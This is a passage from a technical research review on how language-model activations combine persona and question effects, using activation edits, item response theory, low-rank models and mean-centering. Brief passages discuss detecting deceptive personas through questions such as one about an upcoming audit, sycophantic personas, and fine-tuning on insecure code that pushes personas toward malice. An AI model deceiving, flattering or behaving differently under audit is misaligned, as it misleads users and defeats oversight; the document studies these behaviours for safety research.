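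Models also resist changes that normalization would leave intact. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer without changing their length. In six models, small rotations had little effect on later layers. Sensitivity varied with direction by up to a factor of about 70, measured by KL divergence. Directions that separate two kinds of text, such as sentences about men and about women, had more influence than equal mixtures of two such directions, but the fitted curve implies that a mixture needs to be only about 5 percent larger to have the same effect.

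The later layers may also correct the edited activation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, created artificial activations with the same average and spread as natural ones, and found that later layers gradually moved them toward regions where natural activations occur. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a similar recovery after researchers added a vector to the residual stream. Xu's additive prediction is also an artificial activation, so a low KL could mean that most edits of that size barely change the model's output. Testing a random edit of the same length would show whether this is the case.

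*Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) used a control of this kind with three models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Each prompt gave the colors of two people, for example that Lina is red and Niko is blue, and asked about one of them. With two possible colors, the interaction encodes whether the colors match. At middle depth, the interaction accounted for 49, 82 and 65 percent of the combined sum of squares for the two colors and their interaction in the three models.

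Shu then removed the part of the interaction that was common to both questions and replaced it with either a version estimated from other names or a random vector of equal length. The estimated version brought the model's preference between the answers closer to its original value in all three models, so the direction of the interaction matters. But its advantage over the random vector was less than 0.01 in log odds, which is tiny for such a large component. In Qwen 2.5, adding the same interaction vector at the same strength pushed the model toward the correct answer with one set of prompts and away from it with another.

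### Persona information that bypasses the measured token

Xu also tested whether longer answers stay in character. The model wrote 80 tokens for each combination of the eight long personas and three review tasks, and Xu looked for words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for the engineer. The edits in the middle two rows of the table apply only to the last prompt token, at layer 14.

| Condition | Answers with at least one persona marker | Average number of different markers |
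|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 1.21 |
| Additive prediction inserted | 14 of 24 (58.3%) | 0.92 |
| Persona shift subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 0.96 |
| Persona text deleted from the prompt | 1 of 24 (4.2%) | 0.08 |

The marker test provides almost no support for additivity, although Xu takes the second row as confirmation that the additive prediction preserves the persona. For the test to support additivity, the additive prediction had to match the unedited model, and subtracting the persona shift had to lower the score substantially. The subtraction barely lowered it, and the additive prediction did slightly worse than the subtraction. The test does clearly show that the persona's vocabulary depends on the persona text and hardly at all on this one activation. The main evidence for additivity is therefore the KL results, which did not include a corresponding subtraction test.

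The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. Xu took prompts without the persona text and inserted the stored additive prediction at layer 14 to test whether it could replace the missing text. The median KL from the answer with the full persona fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the prediction at several layers at once gave values between 2.81 and 3.04.

Inserting the true activation from the full prompt lowered the KL only to 2.64, so most of the failure can't be due to errors in the additive prediction. The prediction achieved about half of the true activation's improvement (0.21 out of 0.41). This is arguably a fairer test of additivity than the marker test, because the persona text is no longer there to compensate for a bad prediction. The result is less favorable to additivity, although a comparison of medians from 24 pairs is rough.

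The rest of the persona information reaches the answer through *attention*, the mechanism that lets a token use information from earlier tokens. At each layer, the model computes and stores a *key* and a *value* vector for every token. For each later token, it computes a *query* vector and compares it with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to add to that token's activation. Every answer token can therefore receive information directly from the persona text, even if a researcher has changed the activation at the last prompt token.

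A variance partition describes only the token position where it is measured. Models process text from left to right, so the activations for a persona description at the start of the prompt are the same whatever question follows. At those tokens, persona accounts for all of the variance. At the last token of the same prompts, persona, question and their interaction can all contribute.

Attention can also create an interaction after the layer a researcher has measured. The query depends on the question, the keys and values of the persona text depend on the persona, and the model multiplies them together. Persona and task effects that add up exactly at layer 10 might therefore not add up at layer 11.

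Other experiments support the attention route. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave small models multiple-choice questions under personas that differed by a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student". They copied activations from a run with one persona into a run with another and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest effects came from early feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and from attention in layers 9 to 11. Copying the first feedforward layer's output at the persona word alone had nearly as much effect as copying it at every token. They conclude that the early layers build up information about the persona at that word and that attention in the middle layers then passes it on.

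*K/V-Cache Interventions* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the stored keys and values of a terse nurse with those of an anxious programming student in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of the student's typical expressions per 100 words, while replacing layers 1 to 8 produced almost none. Part of this effect could come from the student's own words, which also shaped the stored vectors, but replacing the middle layers still produced about 11 expressions per 100 words when the two versions processed identical words. By contrast, when the study pushed a single late layer toward the student, the model canceled the push almost completely at each step. The study covers only one pair of personas and one question, and many of the expressions it counts are hesitations such as "um", which a malfunctioning model might also produce.

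A persona can also persist through the model's own earlier replies. When Beckmann and Butlin changed the stored keys and values of those replies in Qwen 3 32B and left the rest of the conversation unchanged, the persona of the next reply changed. They describe this result as preliminary.

### When additivity is likely

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, give a theoretical reason to expect additivity in some cases and not in others. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state, ran side by side and together determined each token. Representing every combination of states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A *factored* representation, which gives each process its own perpendicular set of dimensions, needs only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained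 95 percent of the variance in the activations, and the dimensions for different processes were close to perpendicular.

A factored representation is additive: the persona occupies one set of dimensions and the task another, so the activation is a constant plus a persona part plus a task part, and the interaction is zero. If each of m personas and n tasks counts as a separate state, a factored representation needs (m − 1) + (n − 1) dimensions, while a joint one needs mn − 1. The factored representation therefore needs (m − 1)(n − 1) fewer dimensions, which is exactly the interaction's degrees of freedom. For Xu's long grid, it needs 12 dimensions instead of 47.

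Factoring loses no information when the processes are *conditionally independent*, meaning that after each new token the model can update its estimate of each process independently of the others. To break this condition, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. The models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, even though this made their predictions worse. When 20 percent of the tokens were random, the models stayed close to ten dimensions. With more noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost information.

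A persona's tone may be nearly independent of the task, since Yoda's word order is much the same in a haiku and a book recommendation. But an engineer's expertise matters a great deal for reviewing a database design and very little for writing a haiku, so a model that predicts both answers well has to represent the combination of persona and task somewhere. Shai and colleagues' results suggest that training would favor adding tone and task together, but representing an interaction between expertise and task. This is an extrapolation from networks with four layers and no personas.

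Shu found a similar contrast in ordinary pretrained models. When the prompts described both colors and shapes, the interaction between two attributes of the same kind accounted for 41 to 59 percent of the sum of squares, compared with about 1 percent or less for the interaction between a color and a shape. Interactions can also grow with depth. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) separates the activation of a word into effects of the word, its class and their interaction. On the study's scale, the interaction is below 0.01 at the input and rises to between 0.05 and 0.24 deeper in the model. This growth, along with the shrinking opportunity for repair, could explain why Xu's additive prediction fails in later layers.

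Xu's long grid contains the pairs needed to test the idea about expertise. It matches an engineer with an architecture review and a startup founder with a launch plan, and it includes many mismatched pairs. If additivity depends on independence, the matched pairs should have the largest interactions and the highest KL. Xu reports that the median KL for most personas in Gemma lies between 0.14 and 0.39 at layer 14, but does not identify which pairs are furthest from additive. At layer 18, a quarter of the pairs have a KL above 1.17, more than twice the median. All the prompts are in English, cooperative and limited to a single turn, so the grid offers no evidence about hostile or deceptive personas. It also offers none about models with more than 3 billion parameters.

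## Item response theory and what it carries over to activations

Xu's experiment measured each persona-task interaction separately. If the interactions follow a pattern, a researcher could describe thousands of them with a few numbers and perhaps predict unmeasured ones. *Item response theory*, a family of models that testing organizations use to score exams such as the Graduate Record Examination, offers several candidate patterns. The exam data form the same kind of crossed table, with test takers in place of personas and test questions, or *items*, in place of questions to a language model.

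### The Rasch model

The simplest version is the *Rasch model*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each person i a level θᵢ and each item j a difficulty bⱼ, and sets

log odds that person i answers item j correctly = θᵢ − bⱼ.

A person whose level equals the item's difficulty has an even chance. There is no interaction on the log odds scale, because replacing one person with another changes the log odds by the same amount on every item. The probabilities do show one:

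| | Item with difficulty 0 | Item with difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person at level −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Person at level 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The higher level adds 0.46 on the easy item and 0.22 on the hard one. The interaction contrast is therefore 0.24, and this interaction is also removable.

Under the Rasch model, a person's number of correct answers contains all the information about θᵢ in the answers, so knowing which items the person got right adds nothing. A persona vector would be an equally complete summary if persona and question effects were additive, because the cells would then differ from the additive prediction only by noise.

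*Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (Jeon, Jin and colleagues, 2020) uses four imaginary students and six equally difficult items to show how the Rasch model can fail. Two students solve the three algebra items and fail the three geometry items, and the other two do the reverse. Everyone scores three out of six, so the model gives every student a 50 percent chance of solving each item.

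### Discrimination and rank-one interactions

The *two-parameter model* adds a *discrimination* aⱼ, which determines how sharply an item separates high levels from low ones:

log odds = aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ) = aⱼθᵢ − aⱼbⱼ.

The last term depends only on the item, so it belongs to the item's main effect. To find the interaction in aⱼθᵢ, write ā and θ̄ for the averages and expand:

aⱼθᵢ = āθ̄ + ā(θᵢ − θ̄) + θ̄(aⱼ − ā) + (aⱼ − ā)(θᵢ − θ̄).

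The four terms are a constant, a person effect, an item effect and an interaction. Double centering subtracts the row and column averages and adds back the grand mean, which leaves

γᵢⱼ = (aⱼ − ā)(θᵢ − θ̄).

With levels of −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the interactions are:

| | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Level 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
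| Level 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row of the table is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so the table has *rank one*. Along a single direction, a rank-one interaction between 275 personas and 240 questions has 512 independent values, compared with 65,486 for an unrestricted interaction.

The two-parameter model is even stricter, because the same θᵢ produces both the person's main effect and the interaction. Someone who is average overall has no interaction with any item. If all discriminations are positive, the person with the higher θᵢ has a better chance on every item, so this model can't describe the algebra and geometry students either.

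*Multidimensional* models can, because they give each person several levels and each item a separate discrimination for each level. With K dimensions, double centering leaves a sum of K products, so the interaction has rank at most K.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether one dimension is enough for a safety benchmark. They used the outputs of 81 language models, rather than personas, and recorded whether each model passed each of 398 harmful requests from HarmBench. They then hid a fifth of the results, fitted several item response models to the rest, and scored the predictions by log loss, where lower is better. The best one-dimensional model, which also allows for guessing, scored 0.322. A three-dimensional model, which gives each language model separate levels for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests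 to reproduce copyrighted text, scored 0.258.

A more flexible three-dimensional model, which let every item depend on every dimension, had 2,631 parameters instead of 1,039 but scored 0.284. It probably fitted some of the noise, since there were only 81 rows, and many persona studies have far fewer. The one-dimensional two-parameter model did worst, at 0.470. The Rasch model is a special case of it and scored 0.330, so the two-parameter model was probably fitted poorly, and using its score as the baseline would exaggerate the need for extra dimensions.

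By contrast, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider a single dimension generally adequate for language model benchmarks, and in *Lost in Benchmarks?* they assume one for 12 models and 41,871 items. Their models range from Gemma 2B to the far stronger DeepSeek-V3, so overall ability may account for most of the variation. Personas that range from consultants to leviathans could also look one-dimensional if one broad difference accounts for most of the variation among them.

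### The latent space model

Jeon and colleagues proposed another way to describe interactions, the *latent space item response model*. It places persons and items on a shared map and lowers the log odds as the distance between them grows:

log odds = θᵢ − bⱼ − |zᵢ − wⱼ|,

where zᵢ is the person's position and wⱼ the item's. The algebra students end up near the algebra items. Jeon and colleagues prefer distances to products because they are easier to read from a map. The product of two perpendicular vectors is zero whether their endpoints are close together or far apart.

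The two forms are related because a squared distance equals |zᵢ|² + |wⱼ|² − 2zᵢ·wⱼ. A two-dimensional map that used squared distances would therefore produce an interaction of rank two at most. Ordinary distances can produce an interaction of higher rank, so a good two-dimensional map is not evidence that the interaction has rank two.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, applied the latent space model to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They fit it using only the table of right and wrong answers and labeled the items afterwards. Within several tasks, the items grouped by their correct answer. In the Web of Lies task, "Yes" items lay in one part of the map and "No" items in another. A model called BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items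 wrong, and Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the reverse. Apparently, BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No".

Luo and colleagues then gave each model a separate effect for each correct answer. They measured how strongly items grouped by correct answer with an index that is 0 at chance and 1 when an item's nearest neighbors all share its answer. For yes-or-no items, the index fell from 0.96 to 0.37, and to 0.11 when the answer effects could differ between tasks. A version of Phi and a version of DeepSeek differed by only 14 correct answers, but leaving the answer effects out of their scores moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th.

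Some interaction remained. In a sample of 100 models, adding the map to a statistical model that already included answer effects lowered the log loss on hidden responses from 0.354 to 0.332, and the loss fell in all ten overlapping splits. The hidden responses came from the same models and items as the rest, so this doesn't show that the map would work for new models or items.

In a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items, scoring the letter of each option instead of its text also strengthened the grouping, even with the same prompt. In a comparison of 17 models, statistically adjusting for the letters made the ranking less like the one from a test without letters, lowering the correlation between the two from 0.98 to 0.88.

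The largest interaction in a persona table could likewise come from the form of the answer. A sycophantic persona that agrees with everything would interact with every question whose honest answer is no, whatever the topic. Researchers should therefore label questions by both topic and expected kind of answer before they interpret a component.

### A low-rank model of activations

Because the interaction in an activation is a vector, the corresponding model needs a direction as well as two multipliers:

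γᵢⱼ ≈ sᵢ₁qⱼ₁d₁ + … + sᵢKqⱼKdK.

Here sᵢₖ is persona i's score on component k, qⱼₖ is question j's *loading*, and dₖ is a direction in activation space. The two-by-two table used earlier to explain main effects fits this formula with one component. The persona scores and the question loadings are both −1 and 1, and the direction is (0, 1). Every two-by-two table has a one-component description like this, so the fit is not evidence for the formula.

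A question's loading indicates how strongly the question separates personas. In an earlier example, the ghost lay 2 units below the analyst on office etiquette and 6 units below on death. If the analyst has a score of 1 and the ghost a score of −1, and etiquette has a loading of −1 and death a loading of 1, then the gap between the personas on any question is 4 + 2q, where q is the question's loading. A question with a loading of zero therefore has the average gap, 4. The two personas would coincide on a question with a loading of −2, and the ghost would lie above the analyst on a question with a lower loading.

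There are several ways to fit the model:

- **One chosen direction.** Projecting the activations onto a direction gives an ordinary table of numbers. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) of the double-centered table then finds the closest approximation of any given rank.
- **One long row per persona.** Placing the vectors for all questions side by side also gives a table that suits SVD. Each component then has a separate direction for every question. With 275 personas, 240 questions and 4,096 coordinates, that takes about 983,000 numbers per component.
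- **Tensor decomposition.** This method fits the formula itself to the three-way array of personas, questions and coordinates. Each component takes 4,611 numbers.

Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, compared strict and flexible models of this kind on letters in different fonts. A flexible model with 173,280 numbers for a new font produced shapes that hardly looked like letters when used to draw unfamiliar ones. A blend of known fonts, described by five numbers, produced readable letters that lacked the new font's style. Combining the two worked best. On spoken vowels, their method identified 76 percent of new speakers' vowels when the recordings were grouped by speaker, compared with 62 percent for the best method that did not adapt to the speaker. Because they modeled whole observations, their components mix main effects with interactions.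 Double centering would prevent this.

The closest counterpart of the two-parameter model is *amplification*, in which question j multiplies each persona's usual shift αᵢ by a factor cⱼ, and these factors average 1. The interaction γᵢⱼ is then (cⱼ − 1)αᵢ, so the persona vector has the right direction on every question (unless cⱼ is negative) but often the wrong length. If the interaction is instead perpendicular to αᵢ, the persona vector captures none of it. Researchers can distinguish these cases by computing the cosine similarity between γᵢⱼ and αᵢ.

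*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a different kind of amplification, in which a persona boosts the part of the activation that already lies along one direction. The persona's shift would then be largest on questions that already score high on that direction, so the question main effects would predict the interaction. This is a theoretical result about adapting a model's parameters to a persona, and it would need to be tested for system prompts.

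### Lessons from crop trials

Plant breeders get the same kind of table when they grow many crop varieties in many places to learn which varieties do well where. Their *additive main effects and multiplicative interaction* (AMMI) model subtracts the variety and place averages and applies SVD to the remainder. *Bayesian Additive Main Effects and Multiplicative Interaction Models using Tensor Regression* (2023) extends AMMI to more than two factors, which would suit a persona study that also varies the wording of the system prompt.

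Breeders also use a model that resembles the two-parameter one with its roles reversed. *The Multiplicative Mixed Model with the mumm R package* (2018) explains that each variety has its own slope on the main effect of the place, so some varieties gain more than others from good conditions. In a persona table, each persona would have its own slope on the main effect of the question. *Significance and Stability Analysis of Genotype-Environment Interaction using GxEStat* (2026) describes a variant that removes only the place averages and so analyzes variety effects and interactions together. Per-question centering does the same for personas.

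Deciding how many components to keep is hard because SVD finds a leading component even in pure noise. In an eight-by-six table, the size of Xu's long grid, independent noise would put nearly half of the interaction sum of squares along a given direction into the first component, compared with about 1.5 percent in a 275-by-240 table.

*Adaptation of faba bean cultivars across Norwegian environments* estimates the noise in the interaction as the interaction's degrees of freedom times the noise mean square, and keeps just enough components to account for the rest of the interaction. The same correction attributed a quarter of the interaction to noise in the two-by-two example. It requires replicates, which many persona studies lack.

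Predicting held-out data is usually a stricter test of how many components to keep than statistical significance. In one multilocation crop trial, five components were significant, but a model with only one predicted held-out data best. Dias and Krzanowski (2003), in *Model Selection and Cross Validation in Additive Main Effect and Multiplicative Interaction Models*, argue that tests based on distributional assumptions have no sound basis for this choice.

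### Questions that work differently for one group

*Differential item functioning* occurs when people from two groups have the same level of the measured trait but different chances of giving a particular response to an item. A difference in the groups' overall levels does not count. In the HarmBench data, closed-weight models averaged 0.78 and open-weight models 0.51, but Stewart and colleagues found no item that functioned differently once they matched the models on refusal level. Items function differently across languages much more often. According to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), 48 percent of the items in the math benchmark MGSM and 32 percent of those in the knowledge benchmark MMLU function differently in other languages than in English.

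With personas, the groups might be deceptive and honest characters. The simplest measure for question j is

average γᵢⱼ over deceptive personas − average γᵢⱼ over honest personas.

Double centering removes the overall difference between the groups and the question's average effect on all personas. If a question about an upcoming audit still has a large value, it affects deceptive personas in a way that those averages do not predict.

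This measure alone does not establish differential functioning. Suppose the groups have average levels of 1 and −1, and a question's discrimination is 0.5 above average. In the two-parameter model, the measure equals 0.5 × 2 = 1, even though two personas at the same level would respond alike regardless of group. The question separates all personas more sharply than the average question does, so researchers must also subtract the difference that the personas' levels predict. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English answers item by item but does not describe the differences as differential item functioning, because the analysis does not adjust for an underlying trait.

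The result can depend on which trait is used to match the models. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on one overall refusal score, 13 items functioned differently between the two groups. When they matched on separate scores for direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one did. Some of the 13 may have appeared because the single score combined several kinds of refusal, but Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the separate scores can also absorb real differences between the developers. Matching on too few components likewise produces false alarms in a persona study, while matching on too many may remove the deception the researcher is looking for.

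### How far the analogy goes

Activations have no right answer, so the only counterpart to a question's difficulty is its main effect. The sign of a loading is also arbitrary, because reversing the signs of all the persona scores and loadings on a component leaves their products unchanged. Item response theory needs special estimation methods because it infers continuous levels from right and wrong answers. Activations are continuous, so SVD is enough. Item response models are more useful for readouts between 0 and 1, such as the probability of refusal. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) fits the two-parameter model to a mixture of right-or-wrong results and the probabilities that models assign to the correct answer.

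Researchers also choose their personas instead of sampling them. Yost and colleagues fitted a multidimensional model to simulated police officers, and the dimensions of such a model partly depend on which types of officer the researchers chose. If Lu and colleagues had included 50 kinds of pirate, they might well have found a pirate component. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated queries to one language model reduce noise but do not add respondents. Similarly, ten paraphrases of the ghost's system prompt still describe one persona, and a study needs many distinct personas to estimate question loadings precisely.

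The components may have no natural meaning. When SVD gives two components for a table of numbers, a researcher can rotate the persona scores and question loadings together without changing any fitted value. Stewart and colleagues preferred dimensions they had defined in advance, partly because their flexible models have the same ambiguity. Tensor decomposition usually avoids this ambiguity, because each component must keep a single direction across all personas and questions. Amplification is an exception, because all its components share the same question loadings.

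Item response models also assume *local independence*, meaning that responses are unrelated once the model accounts for the person and the item. Persona-by-topic effects violate this assumption unless the chosen components capture them. Researchers can check for violations by correlating the residuals for pairs of questions across personas. A cluster of correlated questions suggests a missing component or a topic effect. For example, the residuals of a model without interactions would contain the yes-or-no groups in Luo and colleagues' map.

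Low rank is also an assumption. Lu and colleagues found few components among their role vectors, but this doesn't support the assumption, because averaging over questions cancels most of the interaction. A direct test would hide some cells, fit the main effects and components to the rest, and predict the hidden activations. The researcher has to hide every coordinate of an activation, because any left visible could help predict the others, and has to exclude the hidden cells from the averages used for centering. Least squares can replace SVD when cells are missing. The components are worth keeping only if they improve on the predictions of the main effects alone. Hiding all of a persona's answers on one topic makes the test harder and more realistic, since safety researchers may need to predict how a persona will respond on a topic they haven't tried.

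If the low-rank model passes, researchers can select questions the way exam designers do, by choosing those that discriminate well. A few questions with large and varied loadings could be enough to estimate a new persona's scores. Scores and loadings also allow comparisons between language models. The directions dₖ aren't directly comparable, because the coordinates of Gemma's activations have no counterpart in Llama's. But if both models answer the same questions as the same personas, a researcher can check whether the same questions bring out the same differences between personas in both models.

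## What each kind of mean-centering removes

Researchers use *mean-centering* for several operations that subtract different averages from activations and therefore remove different things. Some pipelines that center their data lose the interactions between persona and question, but this loss comes from averaging over questions, not from centering.

### Five operations on one table

In a complete table with the same number of replicates in every cell, we can split each activation into μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ as before. Because the interactions and the noise sum to zero, the average over all personas on question j is μ + βⱼ, and the average over all questions for persona i is μ + αᵢ. Subtracting either average, or subtracting both and adding back μ (double centering), gives the results below.

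The last column shows the result of applying each operation to persona B in the earlier two-by-two table. In that table, persona A's activations on the two questions are (1, 0) and (5, 0), and persona B's are (1, 2) and (5, 6).

| Operation | What remains | Persona B on questions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the grand mean | αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ | (−2, 0) and (2, 4) |
| Per-question centering | αᵢ + γᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ | (0, 1) and (0, 3) |
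| Subtracting each persona's mean | βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ | (−2, −2) and (2, 2) |
| Averaging over questions, then centering across personas | αᵢ | (0, 2) for both |
| Double centering | γᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ | (0, −1) and (0, 1) |

Per-question centering removes the question effect and keeps the interaction. In the second coordinate, persona B lies 1 unit above the average on question 1 and 3 units above it on question 2. Persona A lies the same distances below, so the gap between them is 2 units on question 1 and 6 on question 2, as in the raw data. Averaging over questions replaces both gaps with their mean, 4 units.

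Centering and averaging can be done in either order in a complete table. Persona B's centered activations, (0, 1) and (0, 3), average to (0, 2), the same vector we get by averaging first and then centering. A researcher can therefore center every question, study the interactions, and still compute the usual persona vectors.

The table treats the questions in the study as the only ones of interest. If they are a random sample, a remnant of the interaction stays in the persona vector, with the variance σ²(interaction)/n that appears in the generalizability coefficient. In the earlier example, where the persona variance is 5 and the interaction variance 20, the remnant's variance is 0.08 for 240 questions and 2.5 for eight. Nobody can recover the individual interactions from the remnant, so it only adds error. (Per-question centering has a small cost of its own when the personas are a sample.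 It removes a fraction 1/m of the persona and interaction variances, which is 0.4 percent with 275 personas.)

The choice between these operations depends on which effects the researcher wants to keep. When plant breeders subtract only the place averages, they keep the variety effects and the interactions. *Stability, the Last Frontier*, an article on pea yields, describes these as the only variation relevant to evaluating varieties. A breeder can't change the weather at a site and only wants to know what to plant there. Per-question centering suits persona research for the same reason. Double centering suits a researcher who wants only the interactions, and Harry and Feng use it to define the interaction between person and context in written responses.

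Removing a shared shift can also make categories easier to tell apart in brain imaging. Lee and Kable (2018), in *Simple but robust improvement in multivoxel pattern classification*, showed that standard methods of estimating brain activity shift all the estimates from one scanner run up or down together. Subtracting each run's average removed this shift and improved the classification of what people were seeing or doing. A scanner run here corresponds to a question put to a language model.

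A researcher can also subtract the mean activation for a group of questions, such as those on one topic. Activations often cluster by type of prompt or task, and in *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) these clusters dominated the angles between concepts until the researchers subtracted each cluster's mean. Subtracting a topic's mean from persona activations would remove the topic effect but leave the differences between questions on that topic, the persona effects, and all the interactions.

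### Mean-centering for steering

Subtracting a single overall mean has a different purpose. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, wanted to steer models toward behaviors with no obvious opposite, such as writing fantasy. They modeled an activation as

x = af + b + v,

where f is the direction of the behavior, a is its strength, b is an offset common to all activations, and v is variation due to other content. Averaging over many fantasy stories brings the average of v close to zero but leaves b, so they subtracted the average activation on a sample of general training text.

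Without mean-centering, the vectors for science fiction and sports in GPT-2 XL pointed to the same words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After mean-centering, the sports vector pointed to "victorious" and "cheering". Centering at layer 15 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised average accuracy on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from 29.2 to 45.7 percent, but centering did not help at every layer.

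This method removes the shared offset but keeps the content the target texts have in common. That is fine when the vector is meant to capture that content, as with fantasy. A persona vector built this way would include the average effect of the questions the persona answered, unless the comparison text answered the same questions.

### Shifts that all personas share

Although per-question centering keeps interactions, it does hide anything that moves every persona equally. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* provides an example. The study recorded activations for 1,000 personas in the original Qwen3 model and in versions fine-tuned on insecure and on secure code. It then computed the *participation ratio*,

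(Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ²,

where λₖ is the variance among personas along principal component k. The ratio equals 10 if ten directions carry equal variance and the others carry none. At the final layer, it was 10.5 percent lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, so fewer directions distinguished the personas. But the calculation starts by subtracting the average over personas. If the training had also pushed all 1,000 personas the same distance toward malice, the ratio would not have changed.

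Subtracting the no-persona activation h₀ⱼ, as the *PersonaManifold* study did, avoids this problem. With one observation per cell, this leaves

hᵢⱼ − h₀ⱼ = (αᵢ − α₀) + (γᵢⱼ − γ₀ⱼ) + (eᵢⱼ − e₀ⱼ).

Subtracting the baseline's activation on each question removes the question effect and preserves any shift common to all the personas, which appears as a distance from the baseline. However, every persona's result on question j then contains the baseline's own interaction and noise, which make the personas look more alike on that question than they are. These shared terms cancel when a researcher subtracts one persona's result from another's.

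### Gaps left by a judge

As an earlier example showed, a judge that filters responses can make a question effect look like a persona effect. In general, let wᵢⱼ be the share of role i's remaining responses that answer question j. The role vector is then

vᵢ = μ + αᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼβⱼ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼγᵢⱼ + noise.

If the weights are the same for every role, so is the question term, and centering across roles removes it. Otherwise, the role vector still contains part of the question effect, Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − w̄ⱼ)βⱼ, where w̄ⱼ is the average weight of question j over all roles.

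Lu and colleagues require at least ten responses per role, and a role with only ten covers at most ten of the 240 questions. If those ten were chosen at random, the question variance of 50 in the earlier example would leak a variance of about 5, as large as the persona variance itself. A role that passed the judge on nearly every response would have almost no leakage. The vectors are therefore least trustworthy for the roles that a model often fails to play.

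The Assistant Axis is open to another kind of leakage. The default Assistant has no role to fail at, so its average presumably weights all questions equally, while the average of the role vectors gives less weight to questions on which roles often fail. Centering across roles removes the leakage the roles share, but subtracting the average role vector from the default Assistant's average does not. For example, if the models tended to drop their roles on questions about being an AI, the axis would include part of the effect of those questions.

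A small example shows how large the error can be and how to correct it. Suppose that projections onto some direction are perfectly additive, with effects of 6, 0 and −6 for questions 1, 2 and 3, and persona effects of −1 for the ghost and 1 for the consultant. The judge rejects the ghost's answer to question 1 and the consultant's answer to question 3.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average of all | Average of retained |
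|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 5 (rejected) | −1 | −7 | −1 | −4 |
| Consultant | 7 | 1 | −5 (rejected) | 1 | 4 |

The true difference between the roles is 2, but the retained responses give 8. Per-question centering gives 1, which is too small. Only the consultant's answer remains for question 1, so it equals that question's average and becomes zero after centering. The same happens to the ghost's answer to question 3. The centered averages for the two roles are −0.5 and 0.5. The question averages include part of the persona effects, so centering removes that part too.

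The simplest remedy is to compare two roles only on questions where both have retained responses. In this example, only question 2 remains, and it gives the correct difference of 2. *Persona Vectors in Games* applies this rule to altruism, keeping a pair of responses to the same prompt only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 for the trait and the other scores below 50. The rule discards more data as roles are added, because a question is dropped for every role if any one role's response fails the filter.

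When cells have unequal numbers of responses but none is empty, the researcher can average within each cell first and then weight every question equally. Using five wordings per role makes empty cells rarer. If every response had an independent 80 percent chance of passing the judge, about 92 percent of the questions would keep at least one response from all 275 roles. Real failures probably cluster in certain roles, so a researcher might have to drop the roles that fail most often to keep most of the questions.

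The third remedy is to estimate the persona and question effects jointly, by least squares or with a crossed random-effects model. Least squares recovers the true difference of 2 in the example. One way to compute it is to subtract the current persona estimates, recalculate the question averages, and repeat. The estimate rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, and approaches 2. With many roles, joint estimation also uses indirect comparisons, such as comparisons through a third role that answered both question 1 and question 3. But it assumes that the missing cells would have followed the additive pattern, which is doubtful for failed performances.

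### Cosine similarity and the choice of origin

Centering can also change which personas look similar, even without interactions. Subtracting the same vector from every activation changes only μ and leaves all the effects, interactions and distances between activations the same. But cosine similarity can change, because it depends on the angle between two vectors measured from the origin, and centering moves the origin.

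For the vectors a = (10, 0), b = (10, 2) and c = (14, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.98 between a and b and 1 between a and c, so a seems more similar to c. Subtracting the mean of the three vectors changes these similarities to 0.32 and −0.76, so a then seems more similar to b. It doesn't change the distances from a, which are 2 to b and 4 to c.

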